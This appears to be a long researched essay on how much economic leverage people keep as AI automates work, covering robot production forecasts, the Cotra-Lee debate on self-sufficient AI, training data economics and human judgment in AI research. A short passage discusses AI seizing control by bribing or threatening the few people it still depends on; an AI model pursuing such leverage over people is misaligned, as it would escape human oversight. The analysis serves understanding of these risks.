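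Horses never lost their comparative advantage in pulling things. *Machines Replacing Humans* (2012) quotes the economic historian Gregory Clark, who observed that there was always a wage at which every horse could have kept its job, but that wage would not have paid for the horse's feed. Smith puts more weight on the city land stables used and the time people spent caring for horses. On either account, an animal that could still do useful work cost more to keep than it was worth. Owners sent many to slaughter, and by 1956 nearly half of the horses and mules that disappeared from farms became animal food.

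The number of horses and related animals in the United States was lowest in the 1970s and has slowly recovered since, according to Kentucky Equine Research's *Changes in the Horse Industry*. The recovery probably came more from people's fondness for the animals than from any need for their labour. Demand for human-made services is similar and has the same weakness, because it depends on what somebody else enjoys and can afford.

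Unlike horses, people can retrain, save money, buy shares in AI companies, go on strike and vote. They also buy most of what the economy produces, and nobody owns them or decides how many of them to keep. A person whose work had lost its value could live on savings or a pension, whereas a horse depended entirely on its owner.

Most of these advantages come from property and politics, and would help even people whose work was worth nothing. Retraining is the main exception, and it helps only while there is better-paid work to move into. The discussion of *Learning (more) from horse employment history* includes a simple model of two kinds of technology, one that makes people more productive and one that replaces them. If the first keeps up with the second, people can stay employed indefinitely at wages they can live on. If the first improves by 1% or 2% a year while the second improves by 10%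 or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

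## Physical work and how soon machines could do it

AI already writes software and diagnoses broken computers, but people still lay a data centre's foundations, run its cables and pull failed processors out of their racks. This work can give people leverage until robots do it at a price the owners will pay.

### From the mine to the data centre

The *AI production stack* is everything needed to make and run AI, including mines, chip factories, power plants, data centres and their upkeep. Globaia, an online atlas of AI's supply chain, divides it into 109 stages, from raw materials to AI services. At 32 of them, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. Whoever holds that control has leverage, but the people who work at those stages may not.

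Chips begin as very pure quartz, which has to be mined. Some large mines already run driverless trucks, but people still have to be at the mine to maintain the trucks and deal with situations the software can't handle. In their debate about AI's independence, Cotra and Lee discuss many such on-site jobs, including logging, replacing cables on telephone poles and crawling under buildings to connect fibre. Each job may take only a few people, but the work is spread all over the world.

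Chip factories are probably the most automated part of the stack. Machines etch the circuits, and in the most modern factories overhead vehicles carry the silicon wafers between them. Timothy Lee, who says he doesn't know the industry well, expects that machines already do most of the routine work and that people stay mainly to make repairs that require very specific knowledge. Ajeya Cotra doesn't know how much of the work at TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most advanced AI chips, still needs human hands, and she would like somebody to find out.

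Construction depends much more visibly on people. CSIS's *GenAI's Human Infrastructure Challenge* says that nobody can wire or cool a data centre without electricians, pipefitters, welders and ventilation technicians, and treats skilled labour as a limit on AI's growth alongside chips and power. In April 2025, Google announced a $10 million grant to train electricians. This is weak evidence that Google doesn't expect robots to do the wiring within a year or two, since $10 million is very little for the company.

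A running data centre needs technicians to make repairs. A cluster of 100,000 processors with about 88 failures a day would lose a tenth of its processors in roughly four months if each failure disabled one processor and nobody made repairs.

A stoppage would affect AI much sooner at some stages of its supply chain than at others. If power plant workers walked out, a data centre could lose power within days. If a chip factory closed, the chips already in use would run for years, and if a mine closed, the factories could use up their stocks. Miners are as necessary as power plant workers in the long run, but they have less leverage in a short dispute because the other side has more time to find a substitute.

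### How many people AI still needs

In January 2026 Cotra proposed a milestone called *self-sufficient AI*, meaning AI systems with enough physical infrastructure to survive and multiply if all people vanished. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips, but eventually they would need to mine, manufacture and build. Over longer periods they would also have to find new materials as old sources ran out and protect themselves from dangers such as geomagnetic storms.

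If people vanished while they still ran the power plants, even a very capable AI might not get robots into place before the power failed. Cotra doubts that the gap between AI being able to do such work and actually doing it would last more than a couple of years, because the AI industry adopts new technology quickly and faces less regulation than most.

In a later post in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes three thresholds that any sector could pass on the way to full automation:

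- Adequacy: machines can produce something without people, however slowly.
- Parity: losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people would.
- Supremacy: output would rise if the people left, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

Farming has not reached adequacy, because machines cannot run a farm by themselves. Harvests would probably fall by well over 90% without machines, but they would fall by 100% without people. Chess is beyond supremacy, because a human partner adds nothing to a chess computer's play.

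People can keep a lot of leverage after parity. Suppose a chip factory would lose 80% of its output without AI and 70% without people. It has passed parity because it depends more on AI than on people, but losing 70% of its output to a strike would still be a disaster for the owner. In Mohseni's terms, AI reaches adequacy when its independence, *θ*, rises above 0, and supremacy when *θ* exceeds 1.

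Self-sufficiency also requires more than adequacy, because a self-sufficient system has to build hardware faster than its existing hardware wears out. If a tenth of 100 million chips wore out each year and machines could make only 5 million without help, AI production would be adequate but the number of working chips would still shrink.

Cotra guesses that the stack needs tens of millions of people, and she most wants to track how fast that number falls. Asking only whether AI is self-sufficient would hide most of the change, because the answer would be "no" whether it needed 50 million people or 500. Nobody can easily bribe or threaten 50 million people in dozens of countries, but it might be possible with 500. Cotra therefore thinks the number matters for whether AI could seize control while it still depended on people.

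If AI depended on only 500 irreplaceable specialists, they could organise more easily than 50 million workers could and demand a great deal for themselves, like the elite in Mohseni's example. But everyone else would have lost this source of leverage.

People's leverage depends on their skills as well as their numbers. Lee thinks AI could in theory run a society through people who wear cameras and earpieces and follow its instructions, a decade or more before robots can match people affordably. He hopes nobody would tolerate this. He estimates that such a society would still need tens of millions of people, but few of them would need to be skilled, so the AI could replace anyone who refused with anyone who was willing.

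AI production may reach adequacy without anyone noticing. Cotra makes this point about AI research, where no company would hand all the work to AI systems that could only just do it. Likewise, the owner of a chip factory has no reason to send all the workers home to test whether it could run without them. A strike could reveal this, and the workers might learn that the owner could manage without them, as striking air traffic controllers learned about the government in 1981.

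### What robots can do in late 2026

Humanoid robots have attracted the most attention because they could in principle use tools and buildings designed for people. Denain and Rivière estimate in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (2026) that manufacturers made about 16,000 in 2025. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300% YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and forecast over 50,000 for the full year. By the end of September, shipments for the year had passed 38,000, according to Eastmoney's *机构：今年Q3全球人形机器人出货突破1.6万台* (2026).

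Other counts are higher. Gasgoo's *AgiBot Leads Global Humanoid Robot Shipments With Over 8,600 Units in H1* (2026) reports nearly 25,000 shipments for the first half of the year. Tao and Zhang (2026), in *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units*, report an industry group's count of more than 40,000 from China alone. Missed sales probably can't explain so large a gap, so the sources may define "humanoid" differently. All the counts point to rapid growth.

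The robots have also become fairly cheap. CGTN (2026) reported worldwide sales of about 18,000 humanoids for $440 million in 2025, an average of roughly $24,000 each. This average includes small models that could not do heavy work.

Few of the robots do anything like the work that AI's hardware requires. Counterpoint Research found that more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 were for entertainment, research or data collection. About another 19% greeted and guided customers. Manufacturing took 13% and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Most of the growth in the third quarter came from parks, shops and other public places.

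Even in factories, the robots are slow. *Humanoid robots only half as efficient as humans* (Ngo, 2026) reports that the Chinese manufacturer UBTech told the *Financial Times* its Walker S2 is 30% to 50% as productive as a person, and only at certain tasks such as stacking boxes. UBTech said manufacturers were ordering anyway because they feared falling behind competitors. Rising sales are therefore weak evidence that the robots are already worth their price.

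Robots may be close to breaking even on the simplest jobs. At a Schaeffler factory in South Carolina, a humanoid called Digit carries 25-pound baskets of bearing parts from a press to a washing machine. IIoT World puts its cost at $10 to $25 an hour, compared with about $20 for an entry-level worker. If Digit were half as fast as a person, replacing an hour of human work would cost $20 to $50, so the factory would at best break even. Digit also works inside a plexiglass cage to meet safety rules. The employee who used to carry the baskets now does inspections.

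More delicate jobs are harder. Live in the Future describes a three-hour test in which a Xiaomi robot fitted nuts on a car assembly line in Beijing. The robot kept up with a line that makes a car every 76 seconds, but it succeeded only 90.2% of the time, so it failed about once every 13 minutes. A person who succeeded 99% of the time would fail about once every two hours. Plugging a cable into a crowded rack is probably more like fitting these nuts than carrying baskets, and a mistake could disconnect a working machine.

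Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* concludes that robots are not yet reliable enough at household and complex industrial tasks for widespread commercial use. Battery life is another limit. Most humanoids run for two to four hours on a charge, according to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, while factory shifts last eight to twelve.

### Why Cotra and Lee disagree

Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within twenty years, gives a median estimate of fifty years, and sees a 10% to 20% chance that it never happens. Both think today's humanoid robots are not very useful, but they disagree about why.

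Cotra suspects that software limits robots more than hardware does. If she is right, better software could make tens of thousands of existing robots useful almost at once. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from ready, especially the hands. A human hand is full of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to pick something up without crushing it. Controlling force this finely is much harder for robots than dancing, which depends on larger movements.

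Their interviewer, Clara Collier, mentions the roboticist Rodney Brooks's argument that engineers have no sensors that could record what a hand feels, so robots have no data from which to learn it. Others reply that robots may not need to copy the hand. Self-driving cars use lasers and radar to make up for cameras that see less well than human eyes, and a robot might combine pressure sensors with infrared in a similar way.

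Some evidence supports Cotra here. Denain and Rivière note that the company Physical Intelligence has achieved high precision with simple grippers by improving its software. Lee accepts that cheap, reliable robots with poor hands could do most tasks if people redesigned machines to suit them, for example with bigger knobs. A new data centre could have connectors that a simple gripper can handle, but rebuilding every old mine and power line would be much harder.

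Durability worries Lee at least as much. He imagines a prototype that costs a million dollars, runs for an hour or two and needs repairs after a few days. A human body can work for decades, and a cut finger heals by itself. A short life can make even a cheap robot expensive. Before energy and repairs, a $24,000 robot costs $2.40 an hour if it lasts 10,000 working hours, but $24 an hour if it lasts 1,000, which is more than the worker at Schaeffler costs. IIoT World reports that another manufacturer, AGIBOT, has demonstrated more than 140 hours of continuous operation, or almost six days. This is encouraging but gives little evidence of how a robot would hold up after a year.

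Lee bases much of his caution on earlier robots. Six years before the debate, he visited a university where small wheeled robots made by Starship delivered lunches. They worked well and seemed about to spread everywhere. Starship has since grown a lot, but its robots are still uncommon, perhaps because maintenance took too much of a thin profit margin. Lee draws a similar lesson from self-driving cars. Ten years ago Waymo's software handled about 99% of cases correctly, and nobody could predict how long the remaining failures would take to fix.

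They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee imagines that everyone in the chip industry disappears but the machines and textbooks remain. He thinks the rest of humanity could need decades to restart the world's chip factories, because thousands of people in Taiwan each know things like which settings stop a particular machine from failing.

Cotra replied that companies would train AI on this knowledge before anyone disappeared, since automating the work would be profitable. She also said AI might become good enough at learning to start badly and improve by trial and error. Lee was not sure how large the profit would be, because a factory that replaced its staff might save on salaries without producing chips any faster. Collier replied that a shortage of trained people makes it harder to expand chip production, and Cotra added that TSMC is not expanding fast enough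 to meet the demand she expects for AI chips. Lee agreed that companies would push toward automation.

HardwareDx partly supports each of them, because it has captured some of what Google's technicians know but still leaves the hardest cases to experts. This kind of knowledge is also one of the better sources of leverage in the stack until companies have collected it, because a factory cannot quickly hire someone else who has it.

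The last 1% of tasks may be the hardest to automate. Lee expects companies to use specialised machines, such as arms bolted to a factory floor, for 95% to 99% of a job and to hire people for the rest. This is often cheaper than building a robot that can do the whole job. The number of people needed then falls more slowly than the amount of work they do. Suppose the stack has 10,000 sites that each need one person on duty day and night. Covering every shift takes about five people per site, or 50,000 in all, even if each has only ten minutes of work a day.

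Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over these leftover tasks. She compares them to language models, which learned to code, converse and write essays around the same time because they trained on a very broad range of text. This would address Collier's doubt that anyone would bother to automate thousands of obscure supply industries one by one.

Robotics has started to develop the way Cotra predicts. *Where Autonomy Works* describes a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, covering 1,800 trials with real robots and 47,000 in simulation. On nearly all tasks, a model trained broadly and then trained further on the task matched or beat models trained on that task alone. But the best results on hard tasks still require extra training on each one, which is a problem for tasks that nobody has thought to collect data on.

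AI might also become independent without humanoid robots. Cotra thinks AI systems much smarter than people could direct laboratory research and invent tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks it could take decades. He points out that engineers can build airplanes that outperform birds in some ways but are nowhere near building a bird that can land on a branch. This route has no production figures or trend to extrapolate, so it makes every forecast less certain without giving much reason to prefer one.

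Both named evidence that would change their minds. Cotra would expect a later date if general-purpose robotics stagnated or if machines did not take over more of the stack. Lee would expect an earlier one if the number of humanoids rose rapidly, even if they were not very good. That number has roughly tripled in a year, which should move his estimate somewhat earlier. But he also wants to see robots become cheap and easy to repair, and the 2026 figures give much less evidence about that.

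### How fast robot numbers could grow

If factories make *a* robots in the first year and output grows by a factor of *g* each year, the total after *n* years is

*a*(*gⁿ* − 1) / (*g* − 1)

Starting from 10,000 a year, a figure Cotra mentions in the debate, annual doubling produces ten million robots in about ten years and tripling does so in about seven. Production in 2026 is closer to 50,000, which brings these dates forward:

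| Growth in yearly output | Year the total passes 10 million, starting from 10,000 in 2026 | Starting from 50,000 in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 2035 | 2033 |
| Triples | 2032 | 2031 |
| Quadruples | 2031 | 2030 |

Denain and Rivière estimate that robot output roughly quadrupled each year between 2022 and 2025, and Counterpoint Research expects it to triple in 2026. Denain and Rivière warn against extending this trend, because it started from almost nothing and most buyers do not use the robots for productive work. If we count only the 18% of robots that go to factories and warehouses, current output is about 9,000 a year, and the dates are close to those in the middle column.

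Ten million robots may be too many or too few to replace the people in the stack. The number of robots needed per worker is

8 / (*hv*)

where *h* is the hours a robot works each day and *v* is its speed compared with a person's. A robot that works eight hours a day at half speed replaces half a worker, so replacing 20 million people would take 40 million robots. One that works 20 hours a day at full speed replaces two and a half workers, and 8 million would be enough. With annual doubling from 50,000, the total passes 8 million in 2033 and 40 million in 2035. A fivefold difference in the number of robots therefore changes the date by only two years.

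How long robots last can change the timeline more. With output doubling every year, factories would make 6.4 million robots in 2033, but if each one lasted only a week, no more than about 120,000 would be working at any moment. The number working wouldn't reach ten million until about 2040.

Lee expects it to take 10 to 20 years to get from a prototype with all the abilities of a person to 100 million or a billion affordable robots. Annual doubling from 50,000 robots would be a similar pace, reaching 100 million in 11 years and a billion in 15. Lee and Cotra disagree mainly about whether the robots of 2026 are an early version of the right product, in which case the growth has already begun, or whether engineers still have to invent it.

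Factories and parts will limit the growth. Denain and Rivière find that a robot factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money is no object, and two years or more in most Western countries. Most parts are plentiful, but precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb, are not. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. Existing production of the scarcest types would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if all of it went to them. More dexterous hands would address Lee's worry, but they could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which could slow production.

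Suppliers' current expansion plans would support roughly 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by 2030. That is enough for production to double each year, which needs 800,000 in 2030, but not to triple, which needs about 4 million. Tripling would probably require a surge in demand, such as might follow a robot that could do most manual work. Denain and Rivière found that past surges multiplied the yearly growth rate by 1.4 to 2.2. American fighter plane production, for example, went from growing 1.25-fold a year to 2.8-fold during the Second World War. If such a surge began at the end of 2027, they think factories could plausibly be making 5 to 10 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030.

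People would have limited leverage over this expansion. Factories making ten million humanoids a year would need about 40,000 construction workers and 40,000 to 120,000 permanent staff, most of whom would not need advanced skills. That is one permanent worker for every 80 to 250 robots made each year. These figures exclude the people who make the parts, but robot makers could still prepare to replace tens of millions of workers while employing far fewer.

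These estimates also don't account for robots helping to build other robots, as Altman hopes they will. Robots could speed up construction and the making of parts, but only after people had built the first large batches of robots. The estimates also assume that ordinary engineers and managers are in charge, so progress may be faster than estimated if much more capable AI takes over the planning.

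Production of other kinds of robots is larger but growing more slowly. Factories made about 570,000 robotic arms in 2025, and at recent growth rates annual output would take eight years to double. If Lee is right that specialised machines will do most of the work, the stack may automate steadily over decades rather than all at once.

### When AI production might reach parity

The forecasts that come closest to giving a date for physical independence differ by decades:

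| Forecaster | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra | Self-sufficient AI | Possible by about 2031, more likely than not by 2036 |
| Cotra | Parity in AI production | Median of mid-2032 |
| Greenblatt | Parity in AI production and in war | Median of late 2034 |
| Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Median of about 2076 |

Both parity forecasts appear in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, where the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt compares his views with Cotra's. He defines parity slightly differently, as the point when a sector would be better off firing all its people than going back to the AI of 2020. His milestone also covers everything needed to win a war, from cyberattacks to logistics. Part of the two-year gap between their forecasts may therefore exist because his test is harder, not because he expects slower progress.

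Greenblatt and Cotra both expect AI to match people at AI research first, Greenblatt in early 2031 and Cotra in early 2030. Cotra thinks AI systems that had taken over this research would need far less data to learn physical skills. The main task left would then be to build enough robots and put them to work. She therefore expects parity in production only about two and a half years after parity in research. Lee thinks practical obstacles will matter more and allows for a gap of decades.

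Greenblatt warns that the difference between two medians overstates the time he expects between the events. Each milestone has some chance of taking very long, and these chances add up, which pushes the later median further out. If AI research reaches parity quickly, he expects the next steps to come quickly too. People could have less time to react after an early breakthrough than the gaps between the table's medians would indicate.

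None of these dates is firm. Greenblatt says his views are not very stable and that they changed moderately in a single week. He has also mostly left out the possibility that governments deliberately slow AI down. Greenblatt's forecast and Cotra's parity date depend on robots improving much faster than they have so far, while Lee's depends on AI giving engineers less help with hardware than it already gives programmers. If output doubles each year, only about 5 million humanoids would exist by Cotra's mid-2032 date, so her date probably requires either faster growth or machines that each do more than one person's work.

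People's leverage would not end when machines matched them at physical work, but it could weaken years earlier, once machines could do the work adequately. An owner whose machines could keep operating without people, even badly, would find a strike easier to survive. The date that matters for bargaining is therefore when each group of workers becomes replaceable, which might come much sooner for data centre technicians than for a repair crew at a remote mine.

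### People hired by the errand

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) can hire people for physical tasks they can't do. A customer or an agent describes an errand, such as collecting a package or photographing a shop, and sets a budget. People nearby apply, and the person chosen is paid after sending proof that the job is done. In early December 2026, the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles from over 100 countries.

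An agent that needs a package collected depends on a person, but not on any particular person. If one applicant asks for $40, the agent can pick another who accepts $20. The applicants do not know one another and have no union, so they cannot easily agree on a minimum price.

Registrations far exceed the work on offer. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, searched the site on 31 May 2026 and found 980 listings. That is roughly one for every 800 profiles advertised in December, although the dates differ, the searches may have missed some listings, and one listing can have room for several workers. Requesters had already cancelled more than half of the listings. Nobody has published a count of finished jobs, so the number of listings may exaggerate how much work people have done. Two rival sites had one listing between them.

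Most of the customers also appear to be human. YeckehZaare removed advertisements and other posts that contained no request, which left 779 listings. The sites labelled 676 of these as posted by people and 72 as posted by an agent or a bot. Fewer than half of the 779 were for physical work. The labels can be wrong, and a person may have told an agent what to post, but these figures suggest that AI agents were not yet buying much physical labour for themselves.

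The listings also show that those hiring set the terms. They asked workers for photographs as proof in about 37% of listings and for evidence of identity in 31%. In nearly a fifth, they asked for work, availability or evidence more than once. Of the listings labelled as coming from an agent or bot, 75% involved physical work, proof of location or repeated checks, compared with 55% of those from people, though the agent and bot listings came from only 20 account names.

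Workers would do better where there are fewer of them. An agent that urgently needed somebody at a mine in northern Chile might find one profile within a day's drive, and that person could ask for much more than $20. This advantage would last until more people nearby signed up, which takes a few minutes. A technician who knows how to keep a lithography machine running is much harder to replace, but that advantage comes from years of practice rather than from having a human body.

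## Human data and human judgment

A technician's experience gives them leverage only until a company has recorded what they learned, because the company can keep using the recordings after they quit. People's leverage from data therefore depends on what AI developers still need from them, not on how much they have already supplied.

Economists call the amount of something that exists at one moment a *stock*, and the amount that arrives over a period a *flow*. The text on a developer's servers is a stock. Next year's news reports, repair records and expert answers are a flow, and the people who produce them can still refuse. The most a developer would pay for a new batch of data is

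*V*(*S* + *F*) − *V*(*S*)

where *S* is the stock it already holds, *F* is the new batch, and *V* is the value of the AI system it can build from a given amount of data. Even if *V*(*S*) comes entirely from human work, it gives nobody leverage, because the developer keeps it whatever happens.

More of the same data also becomes less useful as the stock grows. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann et al., 2022) estimates that the part of a language model's error caused by limited data shrinks in proportion to *D*^(−0.28), where *D* is the amount of text. Doubling the text cuts this part by about 18%, but adding 1% cuts it by only about 0.3%. If all writers withheld a year's work that would have added 1% to the stock, a developer would hardly notice the difference in the model's quality. The writers would have more leverage if their work contained something the stock lacked,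 such as the past year's news or the faults of a new machine.

Some website owners have started to refuse AI companies access to their text. Shayne Longpre and colleagues reported in *Consent in Crisis* (2024) that within about a year, owners had barred these companies' crawlers from at least 28% of the most actively maintained sources in a standard collection of web text. But the restricted text made up only about 5% of the whole collection, and developers kept the copies they had already made.

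### Learning from machine-made data

Developers can replace some human writing with *synthetic data*, or AI-generated material. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues (2024) described the main danger in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each new model on the previous one's output. By the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. They called this decline *model collapse*.

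Rare material disappears first. If a fact appears in a fraction *q* of passages, the chance that a model leaves it out of *M* generated passages altogether is

(1 − *q*)^*M*

If a fact appears once in 10,000 passages, a model that generates 10,000 passages has a 37% chance of leaving it out. If it does, the next model, trained only on those passages, can't learn the fact, so losses accumulate over generations.

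This seemed to promise people lasting leverage, since developers would always need fresh human writing to stop the decline. However, the experiment mostly replaced the old data in each generation, and developers have no reason to throw theirs away. Shumailov and colleagues themselves found much less damage when they kept 10% of the original text. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues asked in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) what happens if each generation's output joins the earlier data instead of replacing it. In the simple statistical model they analysed, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations. If the data accumulates, the error after *n* generations is at most

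*E* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

where *E* is the error of a model trained only on the original data. The sum never exceeds about 1.64, because each new batch makes up a smaller share of the total. Small language models and image generators behaved in a similar way in their experiments.

Old human data can therefore prevent collapse, and developers already have it, but it contains no information about later events. Synthetic text on the web also makes new human writing harder to find. This raises the value of archives from before chatbots, which benefits the archives' owners rather than people who write today.

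Some training needs hardly any human examples. A model attempts a mathematics problem many times, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. For code, the program runs tests instead. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that this kind of training, with no human-written solutions, had raised its R1-Zero model's score on an American high-school mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71%. R1-Zero still started from a model that had learned from human text, so the method reduced the need for new human data but not for existing human text.

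The method requires a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) notes that the method is harder to use where success is ill-defined or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research. It is also harder to use with robots, which can break things while they practise.

### What developers still buy

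Developers still buy a lot of new human data. They rarely publish what they spend, so most of the evidence comes from their suppliers. Reuters reported in 2025 that Surge AI, which hires people to write and grade training examples, took in more than $1 billion in 2024. In October 2025 Mercor, which recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts for similar work, said it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, or about $550 million a year. These sums suggest that synthetic data has not made people unnecessary.

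Individual suppliers of human-labelled data can still be replaced. Google had planned to pay one of them, Scale AI, about $200 million in 2025, according to Reuters. When Google's competitor Meta agreed to buy almost half of Scale that June, Google evidently still needed the data, but it made plans to move the work to other suppliers.

Demand has also moved towards people with rarer skills. Business Insider reported in September 2025 that Elon Musk's company xAI had laid off about 500 of the generalists who labelled data for its chatbot, while planning to expand its team of specialists tenfold. Specialists can charge more, but each good answer they give adds to the data that developers already have. Developers will continue to need new answers only if they keep finding tasks that some person can do and their models cannot yet.

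The stock of human data is still small for physical work, since people have written far less about how to fix a sink than about how to write software. In *How filming your chores could train the android butlers of the future*, Stephanie Yang describes a new kind of job that requires only a head strap, a smartphone and a list of chores. The Free Press reports that two cleaners and a private chef worked in a Brooklyn apartment at no charge to the tenant, with cameras on their baseball hats. The footage went to an AI lab to train robots to do the same work.

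### Plumbers who train their substitutes

In October 2026 the data company HUMXN extended this arrangement to skilled trades by offering homeowners in Minneapolis, Chicago and Miami free plumbing, electrical work, heating and cooling repairs, and carpet and air-duct cleaning (HUMXN, 2026). The technicians make normal service calls but wear devices that record the job from their point of view. HUMXN pays the service company, turns the recordings into training data and supplies the data to developers of AI and robots. It wants to capture how technicians find faults, choose tools, react to surprises and decide that a job is done, which manuals seldom explain.

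A week or so later, HUMXN said it wanted to buy $50 million worth of data from trades, farms and manufacturers, paying up to six figures for a single business's records and footage. That is a real gain for the owner of a small plumbing company. But HUMXN describes its repair programme as a three-sided deal between homeowners, service companies and AI developers. This leaves out the technicians whose skill is in the recordings, although the founder, Thomas Unise, says he wants the people who create the value to share in it.

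Technicians might sell their recordings cheaply even if they knew what would follow. Suppose, for illustration, that a trade has 500,000 workers, any 1,000 of them can supply all the recordings a robot maker needs, and the resulting robots will cost every worker $1,000 in lost wages. A worker who sells recordings for $500 is better off than one who refuses, because the robots will arrive either way. The sellers together receive $500,000, and the trade loses $500 million. To prevent this, more than 499,000 workers would have to refuse. Data is therefore a weak basis for a strike, because nearly all technicians would have to join, while a repair strike works if most do.

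The trade would keep some leverage if robots needed a steady supply of new recordings. HUMXN chose three cities partly because old pipes in Chicago and air conditioners in Miami present different problems. New equipment will present more. But if robots learn mainly from their own repairs once they are good enough to attempt them, they will produce that data themselves. Robots may still not be close to that point, because a recording shows where a hand went but not how hard it pressed, and Rodney Brooks thinks robots lack that information.

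### When a court sets the price

Authors had less power than plumbers to withhold anything, because AI developers already had their books. They still obtained $1.5 billion from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, by suing over pirated copies. In June 2025, federal judge William Alsup of California ruled that Anthropic could legally train AI on books it had bought, but could not build a permanent library from pirate websites. Anthropic settled that summer, and the court gave final approval in July 2026, according to *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* in The Rio Times.

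The authors had leverage because they could impose a cost on Anthropic. US copyright law allows damages of $750 to $150,000 for each work if the copying was deliberate, and the case covered about 482,000 books. Anthropic could have owed from about $360 million to more than $70 billion if it had lost at trial. Under the settlement, it pays about $3,000 a book. The law made Anthropic's disagreement point (its outcome without a deal) much worse, which the authors could not have done by refusing to write.

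The settlement gives writers much less control over the future, because it covers only past conduct and Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files but not the models. Under Alsup's ruling, a developer can buy a copy of a book and scan it, as Anthropic did with millions. A writer who asks $3,000 for permission is therefore competing with a used copy that costs a few dollars. Another California judge said in the same month that training on books without permission will often be illegal, so higher courts may give writers a stronger position.

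Copyright would do little for the technicians. It protects a particular text or film but not a method, such as a way of tracing a leak, and the rights in a recording may belong to the company that made it. Contracts could protect the technicians better, for example by giving them a share of what their recordings earn, but they would need to sign them before handing the recordings over.

### Skill and preference

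Developers pay people to judge AI output as well as to demonstrate tasks. A doctor who grades a chatbot's diagnosis supplies a *skill*, because the doctor may be wrong about which illness the patient has. A person who says the chatbot's tone is cold supplies a *preference*. Nobody else can correct that person about what they like, though they may change their mind or wrongly predict how they will feel.

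How long human judgment gives people leverage depends on whether any fact could show the judgment to be mistaken. If so, a machine could in principle judge better, and the leverage lasts only until one does. If not, people remain the authority however capable AI becomes. Many decisions involve both kinds of judgment. Predicting whether an experiment will work takes skill, but deciding whether its subject deserves ten years and a billion dollars depends partly on what people care about.

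### How chess players stopped helping

Chess offers the clearest record of human skill losing its value beside a machine. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. A year later, Kasparov helped start a form of chess in which each player could consult a computer, and for some time such teams were stronger than any computer alone. In a 2005 online tournament open to any combination of people and computers, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers beat teams that included grandmasters and finished ahead of Hydra, one of the strongest chess machines of the day. In *The Chess Master and the Computer* (2010), Kasparov credits the amateurs' skill in directing their computers to examine the right positions deeply.

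Many people took teams of humans and chess programs as a model for work in general, but the teams' advantage over programs alone did not last. Programs improved until their remaining errors were too rare and subtle for a human partner to find. In correspondence chess, where players may use programs and have days for each move, nearly all top-level games now end in draws.

A simple inequality describes when a human partner helps. Suppose a machine makes a wrong decision a fraction *m* of the time. Its partner corrects a fraction *d* of those errors but also overrules a fraction *f* of the right decisions. The partner improves the result only if

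*dm* > *f*(1 − *m*)

Suppose the human partner fixes half of the machine's errors and spoils 2% of its good decisions. If the machine is wrong 10% of the time, the partner fixes five decisions in every hundred and spoils about two. If the machine is wrong 2% of the time, the partner fixes one and spoils about two. Once the machine's error rate falls below about 4%, the partner does more harm than good, despite being no worse at the job than before.

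Chess is unusually well suited to machines because the rules make it clear who won and a program can play itself millions of times. Work without such a clear measure of success should take longer to automate. AI research is a good place to look for this difference because it includes both kinds of task.

### Judgment in AI research

AI already does better than experienced researchers in some areas where a test can measure success. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents looked for ways to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, including deception, flattery and giving in to users who try to bypass the model's safety rules. Each agent searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about 30 minutes, and used the scores on safety tests to look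 for a better method. Twenty-eight experienced researchers had up to eight hours each to develop methods for the same tests.

The agents' best methods beat the researchers' methods. The agents' methods also worked on a test the agents had not used and on models up to 4.7 times as large. When Chen and colleagues gave the agents the researchers' ideas as a starting point, the agents did no better. The researchers might have done better if they had had months instead of hours. But a company choosing between researchers and agents would also consider how easily it can run the agents again.

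People still chose the ten problems and built the tests. In *Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (2026), the LessWrong user frmsaul calls tasks like these "number-go-up" tasks and argues that researchers still have to decide which numbers are worth raising and why. Some questions can't be settled by measurement at all, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this second kind of judgment by asking AI models which of two proposals for safety research was better. An AI model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them, discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The test kept only 92 pairs of proposals on which the researchers were confident and the scores differed by at least two points out of five. Claude Fable 5, the best model, agreed with the researchers' choice in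 60% of pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. Most models did about as well as random guessing.

Newer models have not closed the gap. When Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026, two of them scored near chance and a third scored below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE*). With 92 pairs, a model's score can easily be off by ten percentage points, so the ranking of individual models means little, but the repeated failure of very capable models to do well is more informative.

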